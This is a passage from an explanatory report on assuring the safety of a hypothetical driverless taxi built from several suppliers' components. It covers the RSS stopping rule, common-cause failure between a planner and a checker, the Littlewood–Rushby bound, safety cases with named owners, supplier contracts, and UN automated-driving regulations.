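RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes unsafe. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. The car starts from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response ends without a collision, so the same argument applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs for cars travelling in the same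 direction and towards each other.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so in the worst case the gap is 5 metres too small. The formula is useful for dividing responsibility because each quantity in it can be assigned an owner. V can measure its own car's response time and braking. Perception supplies both speeds and the actual gap, so the rule takes inputs from a learned component. V cannot know how hard another driver's car will brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values.

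V could write its missing rule in the same way. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the taxi needs 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 2.4 metres from 10 km/h. If V assumes that the cameras will first detect a person stepping out when the car is 5 metres away, R's layer should approve the pass at 10 km/h and reject the one at 40 km/h. R would be responsible for implementing the formula correctly, and V for the 5-metre assumption and the condition of the brakes.

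Other developers make different assumptions. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety concept as a measure of how safe a situation is, together with a set of allowable actions, which corresponds to R's approved set. The paper compares several concepts in one mathematical framework. One assumes the other driver is trying to cause a crash, while another assumes both cars keep their current speed and steering. The same scene can therefore produce different approved sets, and Leung and colleagues found no universal agreement on which assumptions to use. If a contract requires R's options to be "safe" without specifying the assumptions, R's design determines them.

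### When one fault defeats both stages

Suppose a planner proposes a harmful manoeuvre once in 10,000 decisions, and a checker misses 1 in 100 harmful proposals. If the failures are independent, the two rates multiply, and a harmful manoeuvre gets through once in a million decisions.

Now suppose that half the harmful proposals come from a perception fault that also keeps the checker from detecting the harm. The planner steers towards a pedestrian because the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, and the checker approves for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats two stages meant to back each other up.

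| Source of the harmful proposal | Proposals per million decisions | Share the checker misses | Harmful manoeuvres per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perception fault | 50 | All | 50 |
| Anything else | 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 50.5 |

The rate is now 50.5 in a million, about fifty times the independent figure. A checker that caught every harmful proposal not hidden by the shared perception fault would lower the rate only to 50 in a million, while halving the perception fault would lower it to 25.5. Even if the shared fault accounted for just 1% of harmful proposals, the rate would be 1.99 in a million, almost double the independent figure.

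V could easily miss this in testing. A team that feeds the checker accurate lists of objects will measure and report a miss rate of 1 in 100. V should instead collect the planner's harmful proposals and replay them with the perception data the car had at the time. In this example, the checker would miss about half of them in that test.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, review experiments with conventional software showing that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. Some situations are harder than others, so when one program fails, the situation was probably difficult and the other program is more likely to fail too. Schildbach likewise notes that independent teams tend to make the same errors.

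Those experiments are old, and they do not give a correlation for two neural networks. Networks that share sensors or training data can fail together for obvious reasons, but the size of the effect will depend on the pair. In the SafetyNet simulations, the fallback layer prevented most of the planner's collisions, but the results do not show how many of the remaining collisions had a cause common to both stages. V would need to find that out for its own car.

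### A checker that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proved that engineers can sometimes multiply two probabilities if one of them is of a different kind. Their work began with the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

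Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act, and q the probability that B is not perfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that the whole system fails on such an occasion with probability at most p × q.

The proof starts from the fact that the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. B's imperfection is part of its design and doesn't vary between occasions, so if someone already knows p, A's probability of failure, learning that B has a flaw gives them no more information about whether A will fail this time. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. When neither system is plausibly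 perfect, the calculation needs an extra term to account for both being more likely to fail on the same occasions, and that term is very hard to estimate.

In practice assessors don't know p and q for certain, and a shared misunderstanding could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × p × q. They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, 1 in 1,000 for p and 1 in 100 for q. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If p and q both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000.

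A car drives continuously rather than only in emergencies, so the version for monitored systems fits it better. In that version, the failure rate is at most M + F × q, where M is the rate of failures from mechanisms that A and its monitor share, such as sensors, and F is the rate of A's other failures. In the planner example, M is 5 in 100,000 decisions, so even a perfect monitor could not bring the bound below that rate.

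B has to be simple or formally verified, and preferably both. If testing reveals a single critical failure, engineers can no longer claim that B is perfect and must replace it completely. These requirements rule out most learned checkers. A classifier that misses 1 harmful case in 100 is certainly imperfect, so q is 1 and it earns no credit under the theorem. It may still prevent a lot of harm, but V would have to demonstrate that by testing it together with the planner.

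R's rule layer is a better candidate for perfection, but the value of that perfection depends on which properties the layer is proved to satisfy. R might prove that its code never approves an illegal manoeuvre, but that proof would not protect a pedestrian hidden by a van. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the properties a monitor checks directly from the system's safety case, because the mistake is often in a component's own specification. V would have to supply those properties, since R sees only its own contract.

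### What the selector does with the approved set

R's layer approves a list instead of checking a single proposal, so the calculation is different. Suppose that in 1 scene out of 1,000 the rule layer approves 20 options, one of them harmful, and that its lists in all other scenes contain no harmful options. A selector that picked at random would choose a harmful option in 1 scene in 20,000, or 5 in 100,000.

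Training makes selectors choose some options more often than others, so their choices aren't random. If L's selector chooses the harmful option in 60% of those scenes, the rate rises to 6 in 10,000, which is twelve times as high. This could easily happen if L trained the selector for short journeys, because it will tend to choose the fastest option on the list, which is often the one that a missing rule should have excluded. Di and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning optimises whatever reward its programmers specify, even if the resulting behaviour is unexpected.

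Another selector might choose the harmful option in only 1% of those scenes. The harm rate would then be 1 in 100,000, sixty times lower than with L's selector, although R's rules are the same. The harm rate therefore depends on the selector's preferences as well as R's approval. R's rules alone only limit the rate to at most 1 in 1,000 scenes, which it would reach if the selector always chose the harmful option.

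This suggests that R's contract should limit how often a harmful option appears in the approved set, and L's should limit how often the selector picks a harmful option when one is there. V can then multiply the two limits to get a limit on the overall rate of harmful choices. If V's target is 1 harmful choice in 100,000 scenes and R can achieve 1 in 1,000, L's selector must choose the harmful option in no more than 1 in 100 of the scenes where R's layer has approved one. Multiplying is valid because L's figure applies only to the scenes in which R's layer has already failed.

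L can't measure that figure without R's real lists, especially the faulty ones, so V has to arrange joint tests and repeat them whenever L retrains the selector.

### Rules that are too strict

Stricter rules tend to produce more false vetoes, in which the rule layer rejects a safe manoeuvre. At the extreme, the layer could prevent almost every collision by keeping the car parked. In the RSS example, assuming that the car in front can stop instantly would increase the required gap from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this assumption does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

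Cosner, Chen and colleagues warn in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) that worst-case assumptions about other drivers can make a car overly cautious or leave it with no feasible plan. Having no feasible plan would be especially bad in V's taxi, because the selector repeats its last pick when R's layer rejects every option. A stricter rule could therefore keep the car driving past the van at the speed the rule was meant to forbid.

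Unnecessary stops can also injure people. Suppose the checker in the planner example rejects 1 safe proposal in 1,000, each rejection makes the car brake hard, and 1 in 500 of these stops injures someone in the car behind. These rejections would cause 2 injuries per million decisions. The same checker would let through only 1 harmful manoeuvre per million decisions if its failures were independent of the planner's. ISO 26262 is little help here because, as Schildbach notes, it tacitly assumes that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has switched off, which isn't true of a driverless car in moving traffic.

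Littlewood and Rushby describe aircraft incidents that show the danger on both sides. In one, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls in 1997 when a monitor classified the aircraft's very fast roll as implausible data caused by an equipment fault. The automatic reset that followed temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for a real roll that fast.

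In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system did not use its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They recommend weighing missed warnings and false alarms together, by multiplying the rate of each by the loss it causes and adding the results.

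Some researchers hope to soften the trade-off. *The Safety Shell* (2023) finds that existing ways of handling insufficiencies on the road cannot suitably increase safety without seriously reducing the car's ability to continue its journey. It proposes choosing between several redundant channels, and in its numerical case studies the car was at least as safe and could drive itself more of the time. Cosner and colleagues instead use driving data to learn how road users share the work of avoiding a collision. Each road user gets a number, positive for more than an even share and negative for less, and the numbers must add up to at least zero so that others cover any reduced share. This could make a rule layer less conservative, but it would also put a learned component inside that layer, and R would have to test it as a learned component.

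V should set separate limits on R's false vetoes and missed harms, and measure the two separately. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A crude log would record four failures without distinguishing between the two types. They show that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessors try to use them cautiously. False vetoes are also hard to identify, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. Someone at V has to reconstruct what would probably have happened if the car had kept going.

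## Writing a safety case in which every claim has an owner

V now has a map, a missing rule and numerical limits for R and L. A safety case combines these in one document that shows what V believes about the taxi, why, and which firm is responsible if a belief is wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false. Adelard, which makes software for writing safety cases, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence might be a test result, a proof or a maintenance record. The argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose L runs its selector past 2,000 simulated vans without a collision. That result supports a claim about O's streets only if L can explain why the simulated vans and pedestrians resemble the real ones. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a safety case forms a tree, with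 V's overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

The standard that deals most directly with safety cases for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). It applies to an "item", which includes any infrastructure, service or support process that materially affects the vehicle's safety. O's depot and control room therefore belong in V's safety case, even though V does not run them.

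UL 4600 leaves vehicle design to the manufacturer. The engineer Phil Koopman explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "We're not standardizing the product." *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of the standard as numbered clauses on what the safety case should contain. Each clause has more detailed prompts that range from mandatory to recommended, and some describe pitfalls. UL calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

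The standard's definition of "safe" is circular. An item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. A reader should check V's target before checking how well V meets it.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. Each one is a measurement attached to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is false. Some indicators count past harm. Others, such as the number of unexpected fallback activations, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. Under the standard, a company cannot rely on counts of past harm alone.

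### The interface as a contract

An interface specification that covered only the format of R's list would not have shown that R guaranteed legal options while L assumed safe ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends writing such interfaces as assume-guarantee contracts, in which a component guarantees a property of its output as long as stated assumptions hold. The guarantee can be probabilistic, which suits learned components.

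V's contract for the rule layer could look like this, using the figures V chose for its missing rule.

| Term | Content | Who would notice a failure | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every approved manoeuvre is legal and, beside a parked vehicle, slow enough for the car to stop within 5 metres. At most 1 list in 1,000 may break this. | L, when it tests with R's lists | R and V |
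| Assumption about perception | The list of objects includes every parked vehicle and marks the space behind it as unseen | V | R and L |
| Assumption about response | The car begins to brake within 0.5 seconds | V | R |
| Assumption about braking | The car can brake at 4 m/s² or harder | O, from depot tests and weather reports | V |
| Assumption about the next stage | The car makes a controlled stop if R's layer sends "no safe option" | L, in joint tests | V |

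On ice, the taxi might brake at only 1 m/s². Its stopping distance from 10 km/h would then rise from 2.4 to 5.2 metres, so it could hit someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. R's code cannot detect ice, so R's guarantee depends on O keeping the cars off the road when it is icy.

Some failures call for a message inside the car within milliseconds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that, when an assumption fails, a component report an "unknown" or degraded status, its confidence, and the source of its information. V's perception software would then mark the space behind the van as unseen, and R's layer would send a "no safe option" message instead of an empty list.

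For other failures, one firm has to notify another, so the contract needs to name a contact and set a deadline. L's original contract did not require its test team to tell V what it had seen in simulation.

A guarantee with a single failure rate can also mislead. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night. Suppose V's perception software misses 0.5% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 10% in rain at night, and only 2% of V's test cases come from rainy nights. The overall miss rate in testing is 0.69%. If O then starts a late service in which 40% of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain at night, and the rest in dry daylight, the rate rises to 4.3%. The software is the same, but O's service no longer matches the mix of conditions assumed in testing, so the contract should require O to tell V before changing its hours.

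The CUBICS method also measures the uncertainty that comes from limited testing. After n tests of a yes-or-no outcome, the remaining uncertainty is 2/(n + 2) with the usual starting weight. If the software passes eight tests out of eight on rainy nights, the uncertainty is 2/10, or 20%. Splitting that evenly between success and failure gives an expected success rate of 90%. After 998 passes out of 998, the uncertainty falls to 0.2%. Herd and colleagues tried the method on a single object detector and left linking the contracts of several components to future work, so V has to make that part of the argument itself.

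### The top claim belongs to the integrator

V owns the top claim because V assembles and sells the taxi. V can borrow the claim's wording from regulators. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules it examines treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. It criticises the UN text for not tying the baseline to the conditions in which the system operates. V's claim should name those conditions: "The taxi poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on or near the road when it drives on O's mapped streets, at up to 50 km/h, with no ice."

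V still has to decide what counts as unreasonable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that doing better than human drivers on average is necessary but not enough. They propose six criteria:

- The vehicle causes no more harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable people.
- It does not drive in ways that would be negligent in a human.
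- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- It meets regulators' requirements for specific risks as well as for total risk.
- Its developer addresses ethical and equity concerns.

To show why an average is not enough, Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. V's average could also look good even if its taxis kept hitting people who step out from behind vans.

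The average is also hard to measure early on. The United States has about one road death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo has since passed 200 million, but a newcomer like V would have to launch before it had driven enough miles to estimate its fatality rate meaningfully.

Koopman and Widen's idea of a "risk subsidy", in which one good safety feature hides the harm another causes, is especially relevant to a hybrid pipeline. Suppose human drivers have 100 collisions over some distance, a taxi with R's rules and a cautious selector would have 60, and the same taxi with L's selector has 80. V can truthfully advertise 20% fewer collisions than human drivers, although L's selector accounts for a quarter of the taxi's collisions. V therefore needs separate claims for R and L.

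### A short safety case for the taxi

| Claim | Owner | Evidence | Indicator that would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi poses no unreasonable risk within its operating limits | V | The claims below and V's argument linking them | More injuries per mile than human drivers cause on the same streets, or a rise in harm to any one group |
| Perception reports parked vehicles and marks hidden space as unseen | V | Tests broken down by weather and light | Human reviewers find a parked vehicle missing from more than 1 list in 10,000 |
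| At most 1 approved set in 1,000 contains a harmful option | R | Proof that the code applies the speed formula; replays of recorded perception data | More than 1 in 1,000 in a monthly audit |
| When a harmful option is available, the selector picks it at most 1 time in 100 | L | Joint tests with R's real lists, including faulty ones | More than 1 in 100 in a monthly replay |
| The car stops safely when no option passes | V | Track tests of the "no safe option" message | Any car that repeats its last manoeuvre after the message |
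| The taxi runs only on permitted streets, without ice, and with sound brakes | O | Dispatch and maintenance records | Any trip outside the limits, or any brake test below 4 m/s² |

Multiplying R's limit by L's gives V's target of 1 harmful choice in 100,000 scenes. V owns that calculation because R and L each see only one of the two limits. Each firm should also put a person's name and job beside each of its claims.

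Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Suppose L's monthly replay contains 100 scenes with a harmful option, and the selector picks it 2% of the time, twice the permitted rate. There is about a 40% chance that L will see no more than one bad pick and conclude that the selector is within the permitted rate. L needs a larger test, and V can supply one by adding harmful options to recorded lists.

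Ratiu and colleagues also suggest indicators that monitor the other indicators. One counts cases in which the whole system causes a loss but no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. The van collision would have been such a case, since R and L had both met their contracts. V should treat any repeat as a defect in the safety case and look for the missing claim.

### Finding claims that nobody wrote

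Burton and colleagues call the problem in R's and L's original contracts a semantic gap, which is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. V intended its taxi to drive safely, but specified only legal manoeuvres and short journeys.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes: the world is too complicated to specify in full, the system is hard to predict, and software takes over decisions that people used to make. A human taxi driver slows down beside a parked van without being told to, but when software drives, somebody has to specify that behaviour or train the system to produce it. Training does not close the gap, because the developer still has to show that the learned behaviour matches what was intended.

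They attribute the responsibility gap and the liability gap to the same three causes. If nobody specified how the taxi should treat hidden pedestrians, it is harder to say who had enough control to deserve blame, and the injured pedestrian is more likely to bear the cost. Developers can narrow the semantic gap by restricting where the vehicle drives, but the vehicle then does less.

Ryan and colleagues offer a way to look for missing duties before an accident. Their basic statement is "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. A team lists the actors that develop or operate the system, including the AI itself, along with their tasks and the resources they produce, such as a dataset or a collision warning. The team then draws a diagram whose labelled arrows show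 who has which type of responsibility, who uses what and who is subordinate to whom.

Next, the team tests each task against guidewords, as engineers already do in hazard studies. The guidewords include "missing", "late", "insufficient", "misassigned", "overloaded" and "duplicated". At V, "missing" would draw attention to the hidden pedestrian, "late" would identify a remote supervisor who gets two seconds' warning, and "overloaded" would lead the team to ask how many cars each supervisor watches.

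Ryan and colleagues first applied the method to the Uber crash in Tempe. Their diagram connects Uber's insufficient risk analysis to software that lost track of the pedestrian's path whenever it changed its classification of her. As a result, the warning came late and the safety driver reacted late. They list four shortcomings at Uber that contributed to the crash, including the disabled automatic braking and the weak safety culture. For all four, they record Uber's liability as "not tested" because the company settled the family's civil claim.

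The method also led them to hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture, but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, which may have been involuntary because the staff were under pressure.

Their second example is software they are developing to predict whether a patient with type II diabetes has a high or low risk of complications in the next six months. Using the guidewords, they found further tasks that needed an owner, such as checking the training data and assuring the software tools. But several of the proposed safeguards gave more work to the clinician, who would have to notice wrong predictions, interpret unclear explanations and discuss them with the patient. Even when every task has an owner, some can go undone because the owner has no time. Ryan and colleagues worry that the extra work could overload the clinician, who might then take the blame for other people's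 mistakes.

The evidence for the method is fairly weak. The Tempe analysis started from a published accident report, so the team already knew what to look for, and the diabetes analysis has no accident to test it against. Ryan and colleagues rely on expert and peer review for validation. They do not measure how much each failure contributed to an outcome, and admit they need stricter criteria for moral accountability. Their Tempe diagram also leaves out the pedestrian, because she had no task in the system. Still, the exercise takes little effort, and applying the guideword "missing" would probably have revealed V's mistake.

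### Evidence that no longer fits the claim

A common error is to use evidence about one component as evidence about the whole system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework in which a safety argument for a learned component is meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. V therefore cannot support the top claim with a proof about R's code unless V also argues that legal manoeuvres are safe.

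An update can invalidate a safety case as easily as a map. Suppose V releases perception software that waits an extra second to confirm that an object is a pedestrian, to reduce false alarms. Response time rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so the car now needs 5.1 metres to stop from 10 km/h. R's guarantee no longer holds, although R's code still passes every test. Koopman and Widen add that a bad update can cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can reverse it, because every car runs the same software.

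UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates and to consider whether the indicators need updating too. V can do much of this by having an engineer review and sign each assumption in the contract before every release. The job is harder for generative AI, where risks can also shift with users' prompts, as *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) notes.

People who write safety cases also tend to want them to succeed, so they may overlook contrary evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which writers explicitly state counterarguments, called defeaters. A defeater for L's claim might be that L trained and tested the selector on the same scenes. L would then have to disprove this, run new tests or weaken the claim. V could ask R to write the defeaters for L's claims and L to write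 those for R's, since each has a good reason to find the other's mistakes.

### Waymo's criteria and the charge of self-attestation

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company approves new versions of its driving system. It lists twelve criteria. Several concern how the system is predicted to drive, including its collision rates, compliance with road rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others cover cybersecurity, bug handling and monitoring on the road. One measures improper stops and strandings, which V also needs to track so that R's rules do not become too strict.

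Each evaluation method has a formal owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on each release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and later decides whether to approve the release. It can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, and where. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked deployments.

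At Waymo, owners are responsible for evaluation methods rather than pipeline stages. That probably suits a company that develops its own driving system, but V buys stages from other firms, so it needs owners for both methods and stages.

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, because they think industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore learn who makes the decision at Waymo, but not how safe a release has to be.

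Such secrecy is part of what worries critics. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, submitted comments in February to the US road safety regulator NHTSA on a draft UN regulation that makes safety cases compulsory. It supported safety cases, but warned that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports wants the agency to ensure independent assessment, for example by directing it or requiring outside experts to verify the system.

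Developers' best reply is that reviewers inside the company can still be independent. At Waymo, certified safety experts who had not developed or run the evaluation methods led the writing of the safety case. The methods' owners checked it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looked for bias. Insiders also have access to confidential data and know the system well. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company checks its predictions against what happens on the road.

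UL 4600 takes a similar approach. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to show the safety case to outsiders.

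Internal review can reduce bias, but the company that profits from a launch still decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Results from the road arrive only after the public has taken the risk. Other industries combine ownership with outside scrutiny. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, calls the organisation responsible for a safety case the "dutyholder" and has its own inspectors assess the case. Consumer Reports therefore has the stronger argument. Until a regulator reviews V's safety case, V could hire an outside assessor, give that person the raw test data from R and L, and publish its targets before the taxis carry passengers.

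## Naming the answerable party under automated driving rules

Where V wants to sell the taxi largely determines whether anyone outside V reviews its safety case before launch. The European Union, Japan and South Korea require type approval, which means a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the published standards and the regulator does most of its checking after the sale.

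EU and US law each make one firm answerable. EU law defines the manufacturer as whoever is responsible to the authority for all aspects of the approval, even if other firms did much of the design and construction. V fits that definition although it wrote neither the rule layer nor the selector. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group of carmakers and their suppliers, wrote in comments to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that under self-certification "the manufacturer bears full responsibility for compliance".

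Advance approval and self-certification need different kinds of rules. An authority that approves vehicles in advance can read a long argument and ask questions about it. A manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles needs a test with a clear result. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that American law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A maximum stopping distance from 100 km/h meets that requirement, unlike a standard of "no unreasonable risk".

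*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that international vehicle rules follow the same split. Under a 1958 treaty, countries write binding UN Regulations and accept each other's approvals. Under a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, countries write Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), which are not binding until a country puts them into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt a GTR must explain why in writing.

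### From lane keeping to the whole driving task

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves part of the time. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h, and later amendments raised it to 130 km/h. The system drives while it is on, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when it signals.

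Regulation 157 contains formulas that a car either passes or fails. One deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is more than:

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the result is in seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². With a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A system that had 1.5 seconds and still hit the other car has failed, regardless of which stage was slow.

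UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate under a human driver's supervision. Its introduction, as published on EUR-Lex, describes drivers "who always remain responsible for vehicle control" and who must constantly watch the road and the system. If the car in the van collision had been a private car with such a system, slowing down for the van would have been the driver's job. The same software can therefore leave either a person or a firm answerable, depending on which regulation the manufacturer chose to certify it under, and that choice matters to anyone worried about moral crumple zones.

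Under the newest rules, there is no human driver while the system is driving. On 24 June 2026, delegates at WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185, which cover automated driving systems (ADS) that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a register of UN vehicle documents.

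Of the two texts, Regulation 185 had not yet been adopted in June, although many reports say the UN "adopted" both then. The United Nations (2026) notice to members of the 1958 treaty, dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members (13 out of 60, for example) object within six months of the notice, by the end of January 2027. It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, though a member can decline to apply it from that date. In early December 2026 the objection period was still running, so V could not yet obtain an approval under Regulation 185.

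GTR 26 does not need such a waiting period to exist, but it takes effect only through national legislation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate described a national regulation that follows the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence what NHTSA regards as credible evidence of safety.

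### What the manufacturer must do

The drafters relied less on formulas like those in Regulation 157. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's processes, its safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A few passages were still in square brackets at that point, so the wording commentators quoted from the January draft may differ slightly from the text delegates approved in June.

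The manufacturer must first have a safety management system (SMS), the processes it uses to manage safety from development until the last vehicle leaves the road. Sidley describes periodic internal and external audits. An SMS audit examines how the manufacturer works rather than a particular car. An auditor at V might ask how a worrying test result reaches someone with the power to delay a launch, and request the three most recent examples.

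Section 5.1.4.2 of the draft also requires the manufacturer to manage ADS-related safety requirements through its suppliers. This is the part of the regulation most relevant to the van collision, because L's test team never told V what it had seen in simulation. An auditor who asked V how it learns about suppliers' test results should have discovered this quickly.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the principle but expects practical problems. A carmaker may know little about its suppliers' suppliers, some of which are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and contracts or trade secrets may prevent those companies from handing over documents. These obstacles are real, but V can remove some of them by writing access to test data into its contracts before it buys anything, while it still has a choice of supplier.

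The manufacturer also needs a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must define the conditions in which the ADS may drive, such as road types, weather, light and speed limits. According to UN News (2026), it must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. For V, this means defending the realism of L's simulated vans to an authority as well as to a fellow engineer.

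An independent reviewer must assess the safety case, but the Alliance complains that the draft did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications the reviewer needs. The Alliance also asks who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case and a problem then emerges. Responsibility should probably stay with V. If it passed to the reviewer, V would have a reason to look for the most lenient reviewer available, and reviewers would have a reason to refuse difficult cases.

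After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on them. Sandhu and colleagues list prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and annual safety data. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the permitted conditions, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. The vehicles must carry a data recorder, and the manufacturer must be able to switch the ADS off remotely and keep it off until someone restores the authorisation.

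The definition of a serious event is disputed. One of the draft's thresholds is an injury that needs "medical attention", which the Alliance says could include a trip to a pharmacy for a bandage. Another is a vehicle that has to be towed, and a driverless car may need towing after a light bump that breaks a sensor. Consumer Reports is more worried that reports will contain too little. It wants them to state the number of miles driven, whether the car was outside its permitted conditions, whether a relevant system failed and whether remote staff were involved. Those details would also help an investigator decide whether to begin with V or O. V has to report them, but O holds some of the records, so V needs a contract that obliges O to supply them on time.

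### A standard for the whole vehicle

The draft's general standard is that an ADS must be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The ADS must also obey traffic rules, and its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". These requirements apply to the ADS as a whole. They do not set separate safety levels for the part with written rules and the part that learned from data, or divide the blame for a collision between them.

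This standard covers a failure that the suppliers' contracts did not. R and L had both done what V asked, but a competent and careful driver slows down beside a parked van because someone might walk out from in front of it. V's taxi passed the van at 40 km/h, so it fell below the standard, and V could not defend itself by showing that every component met its specification.

The Alliance objects that a flat ban on causing collisions ignores the limits of any driving system, including blocked sensors and stopping distances, and does not properly distinguish between the driving task and the system as a whole. It would prefer a rule against unreasonable risk. The word "cause" is a problem because, on the low threshold that Porter and colleagues use, the taxi is *a* cause of almost every collision it is involved in, even when another car hits it from behind at a red light. But blocked sensors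 are a poor excuse in the van collision. The car had information that a van was in the way, and it could have slowed down.

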